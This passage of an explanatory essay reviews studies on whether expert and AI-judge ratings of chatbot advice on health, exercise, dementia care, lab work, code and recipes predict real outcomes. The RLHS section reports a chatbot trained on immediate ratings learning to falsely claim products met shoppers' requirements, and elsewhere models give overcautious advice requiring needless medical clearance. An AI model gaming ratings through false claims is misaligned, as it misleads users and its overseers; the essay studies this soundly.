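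For some tasks, a longer recording could answer both questions. If someone follows instructions for replacing a phone's screen and keeps recording until they switch the phone on, the judge can see whether the repair worked. A recording of the bread could show that the loaf is flat, but not how it tastes. The food photographs in *FoodSense* had the same limit. Exercise and care are harder to judge because the result may take weeks to appear, and the person may feel it without showing it.

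Checking whether someone followed the advice is still useful. If the woman's heels lifted on every squat, her worsening knee would be weaker evidence against the advice, because she didn't fully follow it. Repeated failures can also reveal a problem with the instructions. If recordings show most beginners adding extra flour to the bread dough, the recipe probably needs a line telling them to expect sticky dough.

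## Do ratings of health, exercise and care advice predict how people fare?

The woman with the sore knee can report whether it still hurts after a month of squats, which a judge can't tell from her video. Researchers have collected results like this from some people who used AI advice about health, exercise or personal problems. Others have asked doctors, coaches and carers to rate similar advice. The two groups have seldom studied the same answers, so nearly every comparison between ratings and results is indirect.

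### How doctors' criteria become a score

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health questions, and physicians wrote criteria for judging the answers. In an invented example, a new mother writes that she is constantly out of breath. One criterion might be that the answer tells her to get medical help the same day, and another that it doesn't blame the breathlessness on lack of sleep. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria, each used with many questions. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), these make up about 14% of the criteria attached to the questions, and physicians wrote each of the others for a single question.

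GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, does the grading. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same procedure on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates in reply to questions. GPT-4.1 received the question, the summary and one criterion per request, and graded whether the summary met that criterion. The median summary had 12 criteria. About 70% of the criteria described something an answer should include, and the rest described something it should avoid.

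HealthBench also includes a check on the grader, in which physicians judged whether models' answers met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians and reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against them. F1 measures how well a grader finds the cases that deserve a particular verdict without giving that verdict to others. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", giving the two verdicts equal weight. A perfect grader would score 1, and one that always said "met" would score about 0.44, because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 of the answers and found nearly the same score, 0.707.

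Agreement between GPT-4.1 and a physician ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as between two physicians. By that standard, the model applies the criteria about as well as another doctor would. But this comparison covers only the consensus criteria. Most criteria apply to only one question, and GPT-4.1 could be better or worse at applying those.

Agreement among physicians is also a fairly low standard. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, even though a typical case had only two physicians. Little of this disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others, since the physician's identity accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Doctors disagreed no less often when judging answers in what seemed to be their own specialty, but the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases they had graded and consider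 this a weak test.

Doctors disagreed most, in 30% of cases, about whether an answer had properly asked the user for more information. They disagreed in about 26% of cases about referring people to emergency care. When a question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times those for a clear question. Medical uncertainty that more information from the user would not resolve made no difference. These effects explain only a small part of the disagreement, but they suggest that doctors find it hard to rate an answer when they don't know enough about the person asking.

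### Newer medical tests

Later tests found higher agreement on some material and much lower agreement on other material. *MedRealMM* (2026) is a test built from Chinese online consultations that include images. Three AI judges, from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, applied 1,797 criteria to answers in 200 cases. Their agreement with physicians was between 0.81 and 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which has a maximum of 1 and, unlike macro-F1, corrects for chance. The criteria also distinguished good answers from better ones. Physicians with ample time who could look things up scored higher than the best model.

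For *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of doctors, one mostly junior and the other mostly senior, each made the same set of 82,500 decisions about whether answers met the criteria. The groups agreed substantially, but less on some cases than others. The difficult answers were often plausible overall but left something unstated, such as which symptoms should send the patient to hospital or who shouldn't take a medicine. Doctors seem to find it hard to decide whether an answer has implied enough, much as it is hard to decide whether "knead until smooth" is clear enough.

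Agreement was far lower in *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well models explain post-hospital care to simulated patients. Physicians and AI judges scored how natural, responsive, clear and clinically relevant each conversation was. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.28, and two stronger judges did no better than the original small model. *DischargeBench* describes this as comparable to the agreement between its two physicians, but only 20 cases were rated by both. Judges apparently have more room to differ when rating overall clarity than when checking a criterion such as "mentions when to call an ambulance".

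But physicians write specific criteria before seeing the answer, so the criteria can miss mistakes they didn't anticipate. *When Rubrics Fail* found that HealthBench and other tests were less able to detect certain kinds of error. For example, if the criteria check only whether an answer recommends rest, fluids and a check-up, the answer loses no marks for inventing a drug interaction.

All these figures compare judges with doctors who only read the answers, so finding out whether the answers help people requires a different kind of study.

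### What happened when people asked

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people chosen to represent the UK's adult population. Each participant read a medical scenario written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother feels constantly breathless and exhausted. They had to identify what might be wrong and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E. Some participants used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever else they liked, including web searches and their own judgement.

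The chatbot users made no better decisions than the control group. That result doesn't support the stronger claim in a subheading of the University of Oxford's announcement, which calls chatbots "less helpful than search engines". The researchers also compared the participants' decisions with the models' results on standard tests, and found that models that did well on the tests did badly when ordinary people used them.

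They found that users often didn't know what information the chatbot needed. Small changes in the wording of a question led to very different answers, and many answers mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

Ratings of finished answers can miss all three. A HealthBench question is already written when the physician sees it, so a model's score doesn't drop if real users would have left out the important symptom. One answer to one wording is also weak evidence of how the model would answer other wordings. Scores made up of separate criteria perhaps handle mixed advice worst, because an answer can earn credit for recommending A&E in its second paragraph even if its fourth suggests waiting until Monday. An answer that meets ten of twelve criteria scores well, but a worried reader has to choose one course of action and may choose the wrong one.

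However, none of the participants had the condition in the scenario. This made the task easier in some ways, because a doctor had already decided which facts mattered and put them into plain words. A real patient has to notice that the headache is unlike other headaches and think to mention it. But it also made the task harder, because participants could only guess when the chatbot asked about something the scenario didn't mention, such as whether bright light made the pain worse. A real patient would know or could find out.

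Patients can report things that neither a physician nor a model feels, such as whether a pain is sharp or dull, whether it came on suddenly, whether it moves when they press on it, and whether tonight's breathlessness is worse than last night's. Some of this knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's sense. A person with a long-term illness may recognise that a bad spell is coming without being able to say how they know. Real patients also have more reason to ask another question or to ignore advice that doesn't fit what they feel. The trial is therefore good evidence that access to a chatbot didn't improve decisions about written cases, but weaker evidence of how sick people would do.

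The researchers also judged decisions, and nobody's health was at stake. Like HealthBench, they relied on medical opinion about the scenario to judge whether going to A&E was the right choice. That is sensible for a sudden severe headache, where waiting to see what happens would be reckless. But it means that the trial included users without tracking whether an illness got better or worse.

### What coaches think of AI training plans

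The results of exercise advice are easier to measure, because researchers can time a run or measure a jump, but they have more often asked coaches to read the plans. In 2024, Düking and colleagues had ten endurance coaches rate three running plans that ChatGPT had written for a fictional man from prompts with different amounts of detail. According to *The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 studies of AI exercise advice, the coaches thought detailed prompts led to better plans, but they found even the best plan "sub-optimal" and thought it increased the training too quickly, which could cause injury.

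In *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, however, six coaches compared an AI plan with one by an expert running coach, both meant for someone preparing for a first half marathon, and all six considered the AI plan more suitable. They liked that it was short and easy to understand, and one called it a general average of the plans people find online. One coach objected to the amount of running in the expert's plan, saying that anyone who could manage it would hardly need to prepare. Four of the six correctly guessed which plan was the AI's.

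A simple plan may help a beginner, who is more likely to follow a plan that makes sense. Simplicity is also what a reader notices first. The coaches' objection about the amount of running depends more on their experience, but it is still a prediction of how a runner would cope.

People who would have to follow a plan may rate it differently from coaches. *The role of artificial intelligence in sports training* reports ratings, on a five-point scale, of weekly plans that ChatGPT-4 wrote for elite swimmers. Coaches gave the plan for distance swimmers an average of 3.6 and the plan for sprinters 3.7, while the swimmers gave them 2.8 and 3.1. Perhaps the swimmers could imagine how the sessions would feel later in the week, or preferred their own coaches' plans. The researchers left the effect on performance to future studies, so we don't know which group's ratings predict it better.

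The scoring form also affects what coaches look for. In *A professional assessment of training plans for muscle hypertrophy and maximal strength*, coaches with at least two years' experience scored AI plans from 1 to 5 on points such as health screening, a defined goal and a way to test the person's starting level. A coach can check all of these by reading the plan, but a plan that includes them all can still leave the person too sore to attend the third session.

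Reading the advice is much better suited to finding danger. He and colleagues found safety problems in 14 of the 24 studies they reviewed. In one, a model wrote a plan with high-intensity intervals, heavy lifting and rapid head movements for an imaginary patient with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Heavy lifting raises the pressure in the eye and can lead to a detached retina. In another, models often suggested heavy deadlifts to people with a history of a slipped disc in the lower back. An expert can reject these plans immediately, and it would be wrong to ask a patient to try them first.

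Models have also given overly cautious advice. In one of the reviewed studies, more than half of the inaccuracies came from telling people to get medical clearance they didn't need. An expert can also spot this error by reading the advice, but finding out how much less fit an overcautious plan leaves people requires having them train on it.

### What happened when people trained

In six of the 24 studies, people trained with help from an AI. The review's summary gives these results.

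| Who trained | What the AI plan was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 untrained men | A personal trainer | Trainer's group improved on every measure listed; AI group on one |
| 87 untrained students | A programme written by a person | Human programme better for cardiovascular endurance and for men's leg endurance |
| 43 college volleyball players | A programme written by a person | Human programme better for jumping height from both feet |
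| 30 blind female students with flat feet | Ordinary physical education classes | AI plan better for balance and foot posture |
| 9 overweight male students | No programme | AI plan better for body mass index, recovery of heart rate and standing up from a chair |
| 10 male swimmers | The same model without access to reference material | Version with reference material led to a larger drop in stroke count |

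According to the review's abstract, AI plans did worse than those of human experts in five of six comparisons. Its table contains only three such comparisons, all from small trials. The AI plan did worse in all three, but this is much less evidence than the abstract suggests.

The comparison with a personal trainer is the hardest to interpret. In the trial reported in *Digital coaches*, men trained three times a week for 12 weeks, either under a trainer's supervision or alone with GPT-4's recommendations. A trainer can correct a lift, add weight when a set looks easy, and notice when someone is about to give up, so the supervised men might have done better even if both groups had followed the same plan. The summary also reports whether each group improved significantly, which doesn't test whether one improved more than the other. With ten men in each group, a real improvement could easily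 fail to reach significance.

The trials with students and volleyball players are more useful for judging a written plan, since both groups had one. Among the students, the human plan worked for both sexes, but the AI plan produced no significant improvement in women. However, the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random in either trial, and the difference in the volleyball players' jumps was borderline. Both trials also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far less capable than current models.

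These results loosely fit the middling marks that Düking's coaches gave to AI running plans, but the coaches rated different plans from the ones people followed in the trials. The review doesn't mention experts rating the plan in advance in any of the six trials, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a plan that coaches rate 4 helps people more than one they rate 3.

The trials also provide little evidence about injuries. The six had 199 participants in total, many of whom weren't using an AI plan, and the review's table of results has no injury figures. Trials of this size would probably not reveal that a plan injured one runner in 50, which would be a serious problem for a chatbot with millions of users. For now, the coaches' warning about increasing training too quickly rests on their experience with other runners.

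Newer research hasn't changed the balance much. In *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?*, Liu, Huang and Shen (2026) found 64 studies in a search up to February 2026. Two were randomised trials, and five others tested an intervention without random assignment. *Feasibility of a teacher-supervised ChatGPT-assisted workflow for individualized exercise planning* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a six-week pilot in which a coin toss decided which of two university classes got AI-assisted teaching. With only one class in each group, a difference between them could come from the teacher, the timetable or the students as easily as from the plans. Teachers also supervised the AI's plans, so the pilot tests the AI and the teachers together.

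### Carers and clinicians on dementia advice

Family members who look after someone with dementia know things about the person that a neurologist doesn't. Saeidnia, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT's responses to information needs and information seeking*, compared how family carers and professionals rated ChatGPT's answers. They drew up 118 questions from research on what carers want to know, put them to ChatGPT in April 2023, and showed the answers to 15 family carers and 15 neurologists and nurses in Iran. Both groups rated how well ChatGPT had met 31 kinds of need.

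The family carers gave it an average of 3.77 out of 5 and the professionals 3.13. The researchers chose participants deliberately, not at random, so they did not test whether the gap was statistically significant. The gap might well be different with two new groups of 15.

The interviews help explain the ratings. Family carers praised ChatGPT for being quick and easy, and one compared it to having someone explain the results of a web search. Professionals also liked the speed, but several wanted an expert to check the content. The two groups were probably judging different things. A family carer who has spent an evening searching online may give high marks to any clear answer, while a nurse is more likely to ask whether it is correct. The study didn't have carers use the answers at home and report back, so it can't show whose ratings were the better guide to how people would fare.

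This is the opposite of the gap in swimming, where the people who would have to follow the plan were more critical of it than the coaches were. Elite swimmers already have expert plans to compare with, while many family carers have nobody to ask. So users are not always more lenient than professionals, or always stricter.

Two other studies used questions from carers. In *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT Responses to Dementia Caregivers' Questions*, a team from several professions rated ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 60 Reddit posts about memory loss, aggression and driving. Posts on each topic averaged more than 200 words, which suggests how much carers say about their circumstances when they write to people. In *Comprehensiveness and Readability of ChatGPT's Answers to Dementia Family Caregivers' Questions*, Han, Aryoyudanta and Choi (2024) took 24 questions about moving to hospice or palliative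 care from an online forum and judged 10 of the answers comprehensive. Both teams measured the quality of the text, but a comprehensive answer about hospice care may still be too much for an exhausted carer to take in.

Care advice is also unusual because one person follows it and another lives with much of the result. Suppose a man with dementia refuses to wash, and a chatbot suggests that his son run the bath first and then invite him in without discussing it. The son might report success because his father got into the bath, even if his father was frightened the whole time and couldn't say so later. The same approach could also work one day and lead to a struggle on another. Even if a neurologist, the son and an AI judge all approved of the suggestion on reading it, the son's report after trying it would be only part of the evidence of how well it worked.

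### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what people do after getting personal advice from a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported what they had done and how they felt.

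Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one measure of wellbeing. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed. Depression or anxiety symptoms clearly worsened for about 6% to 8% of people in each group, and there was no sign that personal advice made this more or less likely.

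The advice scored well on the available ratings. The team had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors write criteria and grade sample answers, then used those grades to train a small model to recognise harmful advice. This AI judge was 96% accurate at separating safe answers from harmful ones, but that figure leaves out answers in the middle of the harm scale, where a mistake is most likely. It picked the exact level out of five only 70% of the time. The judge screened every message during the study and blocked those it classified as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written.

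A judge trained on professional opinion had passed the advice as safe, and most people who received it followed it, but they ended up no happier than people who had talked about gardening or football. A safety check isn't meant to predict benefit. Luettgau and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which users preferred personal advice from AI to equivalent advice from people who weren't experts. The two results can both be true, because their own trial compared AI advice with a chat about hobbies, and users can prefer AI advice to human advice even when neither does much for their wellbeing.

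Straight after the conversation, participants rated how concrete, safe and valuable the advice was. None of these ratings clearly predicted whether they would follow the advice either, but their stated intention to follow it did, and so did finding it surprising.

People's later impressions of advice can also mislead. People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher than those who hadn't, on a five-point scale of whether it had made them feel better, and their wellbeing had improved more. This doesn't prove that the advice worked, because the difference was just as large in the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps doing almost anything constructive helps, or perhaps people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and feel better. Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since nobody checked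 whether they had followed the advice.

The study doesn't show that the advice was useless. A general measure of wellbeing could easily miss a stiff neck that got better or a difficult conversation that went well, and two or three weeks is a short time to change jobs. The study also compared conversations with the same chatbot, so it can't show how people would have felt with no conversation at all. The chatbot was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

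### How much of the result is up to the user?

A poor result does not necessarily mean the advice was poor. The physician who approved an answer may have been right about the text, and the patient may have read only half of it and gone against what it said. Similarly, rejecting a bread recipe whenever someone bakes a flat loaf would rule out some good recipes. By this argument, the Oxford trial shows that people are bad at describing symptoms, and the exercise trials show that people train harder when someone is watching.

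The argument works well against the trial with the personal trainer, where one group had help that the other lacked. It works less well against the Oxford trial, which assigned chatbots at random, so careless readers and people who describe things poorly should have been spread about evenly between the groups. The control group did just as well without a chatbot, so something about using one cancelled out any benefit its medical knowledge should have brought.

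The ratings still support a narrower claim. A high score on HealthBench is decent evidence that doctors would approve of a model's answers to questions like those in the test. It is weaker evidence that a member of the public will make a better decision after using the model, because that also depends on what the person types and what they take from the reply. Medical researchers similarly distinguish between whether a treatment works under ideal conditions and whether it works in ordinary practice. A company or newspaper overstates the evidence if it uses doctors' approval of a model's answers to claim that the model improves people's decisions.

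Some of the user's failings are also the adviser's responsibility. A good GP doesn't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. HealthBench includes criteria about seeking more information, but physicians disagreed on these most often. When two doctors can't agree whether an answer should have asked another question, an AI judge trained to match them has no clear standard to learn.

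Luettgau and colleagues tested a small part of this. Before the conversation, they gave GPT-4o the personal details and questionnaire answers of some participants but not others. Among people discussing a problem, 77.7% followed the advice when GPT-4o had this information, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their wellbeing was slightly higher at the follow-up. The two groups were made up of similar people and differed only in how much information the model had about them. Even with the extra information, discussing a problem with GPT-4o improved wellbeing no more than chatting with it about hobbies.

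## What would it take to test advice by carrying it out?

A full test of practical advice needs people who follow it, a similar group who manage without it, and someone who checks the results without knowing who was in which group. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots had a comparison group, but its participants only chose what they would do. In a more recent trial, novices spent eight weeks doing the physical work.

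### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people with little training do practical laboratory work. Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could spread dangerous skills, but most earlier evidence came from written tests. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

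The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the team assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but they also overestimated how many people would succeed without it. So part of their mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for any novice. That difficulty is also why the comparison group matters. Without it, a success rate of 5.2% would have looked like proof that the models gave terrible advice.

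So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team then pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest harm to a large benefit. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to treat the estimate as provisional. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, even when they didn't finish.

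These results are much less impressive than the models' written-test scores. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their performance on biology tests, and note that leading models outscore experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. One possible reason is that experts write the test questions, while novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Another is that people didn't use everything the models could do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more heavily did no better on the one task with enough successes to check.

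Tacit knowledge may also explain some of the gap. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the team suggests that demonstrations convey some skills better than text. However, more than half of the group without AI managed one task that the team had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people following the models' advice became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

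The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. The trial tested access to a chatbot rather than particular answers, so it can't show whether a rater could have picked out the good answers. Researchers could test that by asking raters to score the saved conversations and comparing the scores with how far each person got. Repeating the whole trial for every new model would take a lot of people's time. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours.

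### Watching where readers get stuck

Smaller tests are routine in some jobs. Some cookbook and magazine publishers have test kitchens, where cooks make a recipe before it goes to print. Makers of medical devices such as inhalers may watch intended users follow the instructions. These tests are usually meant to improve the instructions, which takes fewer people than measuring a success rate. If one of ten testers attaches a part backwards, the writer learns that the sentence can mislead people, though not how often.

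Having an expert read a text may cost less than testing it with readers, but two Dutch studies of public information brochures suggest that experts miss most of the problems readers find. For *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), 15 technical writers marked the places in a brochure where they expected readers to have trouble. Thirty people from its intended audience then evaluated it, and the two sets of problems hardly overlapped. *The evaluation of text quality* (Lentz and De Jong, 1997) repeated the comparison with a government brochure about alcohol, using experts on the subject and the audience as well as technical writers. On average, the experts predicted less than 15% of the problems that readers had reported.

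The experts also listed many problems that no reader had mentioned. Some of these may have been real, because a group of readers can easily overlook a false statement or a difficulty that affects few people. But more than 70% of the problems a typical expert listed were on nobody else's list. If experts were good at spotting real problems that readers miss, their lists should have overlapped more.

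Lentz and De Jong (2005), in *Anticipating reader problems*, later asked experts to judge how likely and serious each of a set of reader problems was, and to explain why. They used the answers to identify six mental shortcuts that may stop experts from concentrating on the reader.

These studies are old, and the brochures gave information, so readers reported trouble with the text rather than with carrying out advice. Still, a rater who decides whether "knead until smooth" will confuse a beginner is predicting readers' problems, as the Dutch experts did. Researchers could test an AI judge the same way by having it list likely problems before a group of beginners tries the recipe, then counting how many of the beginners' problems were on the list. The test would need only a few dozen beginners, and researchers could reuse the results for every new judge.

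### When trying takes seconds

A rater can test computer code with little effort because a machine carries out the instructions. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public platform where a user asks for a program, two unnamed models each write one, and the platform runs both. The user can interact with the results before voting for the better program, a tie, or neither. In one example, a user asks for a photo gallery website. Both programs look reasonable as code, but when they run, one produces an attractive grid of pictures and the other does not.

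Everybody on the platform could run the code, so without a comparison group that only read it, the votes can't show directly how often running a program changes someone's mind. Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often misjudged whether code was correct without running it. Their own evidence comes from 15 AI models, which were given about 4,700 pairs of programs, first as code alone and then with the results, such as error messages and screenshots. The models had to predict which program the human voter had preferred, or whether the voter had called it a draw.

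| AI judge | Matched the human vote, code only | Matched the human vote, code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Seeing the results helped 13 of the 15 models. It helped most with programs meant to produce something visual. For programs that draw diagrams, Qwen's score rose from 56% to 77%. The two models whose scores fell were both versions of InternVL3, so a judge also has to be able to understand the evidence. Even the best judge disagreed with a third of the votes. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read code and screenshots better.

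People who ran the code agreed with each other fairly well. Two experienced programmers ran the programs from 470 of the conversations and voted again without seeing the original votes. One agreed with the original voters 80% of the time and the other 86%, and they agreed with each other 83% of the time. Most disagreements were over pairs of programs that both ran but handled input or errors differently, so each person's vote depended on what they happened to try.

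The platform recorded 5,557 sessions in which someone interacted with a running program, and 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to see that a page loads, but not whether it still works after a hundred visitors have used it. Similarly, a cook who tastes a sauce from the spoon doesn't learn how it will taste tomorrow.

Running the code also doesn't settle which program people prefer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed the same votes and found that preferences between models often remained hard to separate. Voters also care about how readable, efficient and pleasant to use a program is, and reasonable people weigh these differently. Trying out two bread recipes would have the same problem if both produced decent loaves. It could show that both work, but the choice between them would depend on whether someone likes a thick crust.

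### Cooking 50 recipes out of 1,000

Baking takes time, but researchers can find out how far to trust an AI judge by trying a random sample of recipes. Suppose the judge reads 1,250 recipes from a chatbot and passes 1,000. Researchers pick 50 of those 1,000 at random, have someone cook each one, and find that 10 fail.

The estimated failure rate among the passed recipes is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, at about 10% to 34%. So about 800 of the 1,000 recipes that the judge passed probably work, though the number could plausibly be from roughly 660 to 900.

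The judge passed 80% of the chatbot's recipes, but only about 80% of those work, so about 64% of all the recipes both passed and work. The total share that work could be higher, because the judge may have rejected some good recipes. The researchers therefore also cook 20 of the 250 rejected recipes, and 5 turn out fine.

| The judge's verdict | Recipes | Cooked | Worked | Estimated number that work |
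|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 800 |
| Rejected | 250 | 20 | 5 | about 63 |
| Total | 1,250 | 70 | 45 | about 863, or 69% |

The corrected score is 69%, not 80%. Correction can also change which of two chatbots looks better. Suppose the judge passes 84% of a rival's recipes, but 15 out of 50 of those passed recipes fail when cooked. Then only about 59% of the rival's recipes both pass and work, compared with 64% for the first chatbot. This reverses the ranking, although the difference between the first chatbot's 10 failures and the rival's 15 could easily be due to chance.

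Cooking more recipes narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of try-outs. Halving the width takes four times as many try-outs, so the researchers would have to cook 150 more recipes, 200 in total. If 40 of the 200 failed, the interval would be about 15% to 26%. Halving it again would take about 800 try-outs in total, which would mean cooking nearly all the recipes.

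Trying out the slow-cooker nuts would cost $70 in wages, by the earlier estimate. At that rate, cooking 50 recipes would cost $3,500 and cooking 200 would cost $14,000, before ingredients. Chang and colleagues spent about $3,500 on people who only read the instructions, so a research team that can already pay human raters could afford a sample of 50, at least for advice that takes a few hours to follow.

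The researchers have to decide what counts as failure before anyone starts cooking. "The loaf rose and baked through" is easy to check, but "the loaf tasted good" would need a tasting panel, since individual tasters agree so little. The researchers also have to choose the cooks. If professional bakers try the recipes, they will fix some bad ones without noticing, and the test will underestimate how often beginners fail. If only one beginner tries each recipe, some failures will be the cook's bad luck. That matters less for the overall failure rate, which is supposed to include ordinary bad luck, but several people need to try the same recipe to tell whether it is at fault.

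From this sample, the researchers have also found only 10 of the roughly 200 passed recipes that probably fail. They can look for a common cause among those 10. If six failed because the baking time was too short, the researchers can add baking times to the judge's rubric and rerun the judge on the 950 recipes that nobody cooked. They then need a new sample to check the new verdicts. They also need a new sample whenever developers train the chatbot on the judge's scores, because the chatbot may learn to write recipes that pass the judge but fail when cooked.

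Trying out advice is most likely to miss rare dangers. Even if all 50 recipes had worked, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. If a recipe's instructions injured one cook in 1,000, about 3,000 people would have to try it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. Experts would also have to remove plainly dangerous advice before anyone tried it, so the estimated failure rate would apply only to the advice that remained.

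### Asking users later

Users of popular chatbots already try far more advice than any research team could. A company could ask them a few days later whether the advice worked. By then, they could describe what happened when they followed it, which they can't do in a message sent straight after reading the answer. With millions of users, such reports could also reveal rare problems that a sample of 50 would almost certainly miss.

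The main difficulty is that most people won't reply. Suppose 300 people bake bread from a recipe they were given, and 60 of them answer a follow-up question. If 54 say the bread was good, the success rate looks like 90%. But the true rate could be anywhere from 18%, if the other 240 loaves all failed, to 98%, if they were all good. Having more users wouldn't narrow this range if the reply rate stayed the same. It would help more to pick a few of the people who didn't reply at random and try hard to get answers from them, for instance by paying them. Luettgau and colleagues got follow-up answers from nearly all their participants, but they had recruited those people for a study.

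The follow-up should ask about something the user saw, such as "Did the dough double in size?" If it asks "Was the advice helpful?", users may mistake longer advice for better advice, as people did in *Tips From the Top*. The follow-up should also ask what the user changed, because a successful loaf isn't evidence that the recipe works if the baker doubled the yeast.

Even an accurate report from a user doesn't show what would have happened with different advice. A company could randomly give each user one of two reasonable answers, then compare the reports from the two groups. Other influences on the reports, such as old yeast, natural recovery and forgetful users, should affect both groups about equally. This would be harmless with two bread recipes, and useful with two sets of stretches that physiotherapists consider safe. Nobody should do it with advice about chest pain when doctors already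 know which answer is right.

### Rating a simulated outcome

Another substitute is to have raters score the advice after seeing what would probably happen if someone followed it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed this method for training chatbots. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and that the chatbot can influence the prediction. For example, a chatbot can get a high rating by promising that a product will be wonderful, because the person gives the rating before the product arrives. Training on such ratings rewards chatbots for making promises.

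In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a simulated shopper, played by a larger model, choose between three products whose features only the chatbot could see. In one version of the training, the shopper rated the chatbot straight after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first learned how the purchase had turned out, for example that the television lacked the 8K resolution it needed. As training on immediate ratings continued, the shopper's satisfaction rose, but its purchases got worse. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't.

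The team then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the item met their requirement and could return it. Finally, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
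| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots scored almost the same on the first rating. A company that collected only that rating would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though people regretted far fewer of the decisions they made with it. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people's immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in how useful advice is.

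It is less clear that simulation would work for a recipe. In the shop, the simulator can easily work out the outcome because it only has to look up whether the television has 8K resolution. For bread, it would have to predict whether the dough will rise in a cold kitchen, which a judge that only reads the advice may also be unable to do. The model that approved of the citric acid brownie would presumably have simulated a guest who liked it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for processes with many stages and complicated causes.

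A second advantage of the method in the shop is that the simulator doesn't need to read the conversation, so flattering language can't affect the outcome it reports. Its mistakes may make training less effective, but they don't reward the chatbot for exaggerating. This advantage may not carry over to cooking, where the simulator has to read the recipe because the recipe determines what the cook does. A promise of "a perfectly crisp crust every time" might then affect the simulated loaf. Developers could remove such promises and pass on only the ingredients and steps, but a plausible method that doesn't work could still mislead the simulator.

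Simulated outcomes would probably be most useful where the result follows from facts already recorded. A simulator could check whether a replacement screen fits a particular phone, or whether a meal plan contains an ingredient the user is allergic to. If nobody has recorded the result, someone has to try the advice first.

### Robots as testers

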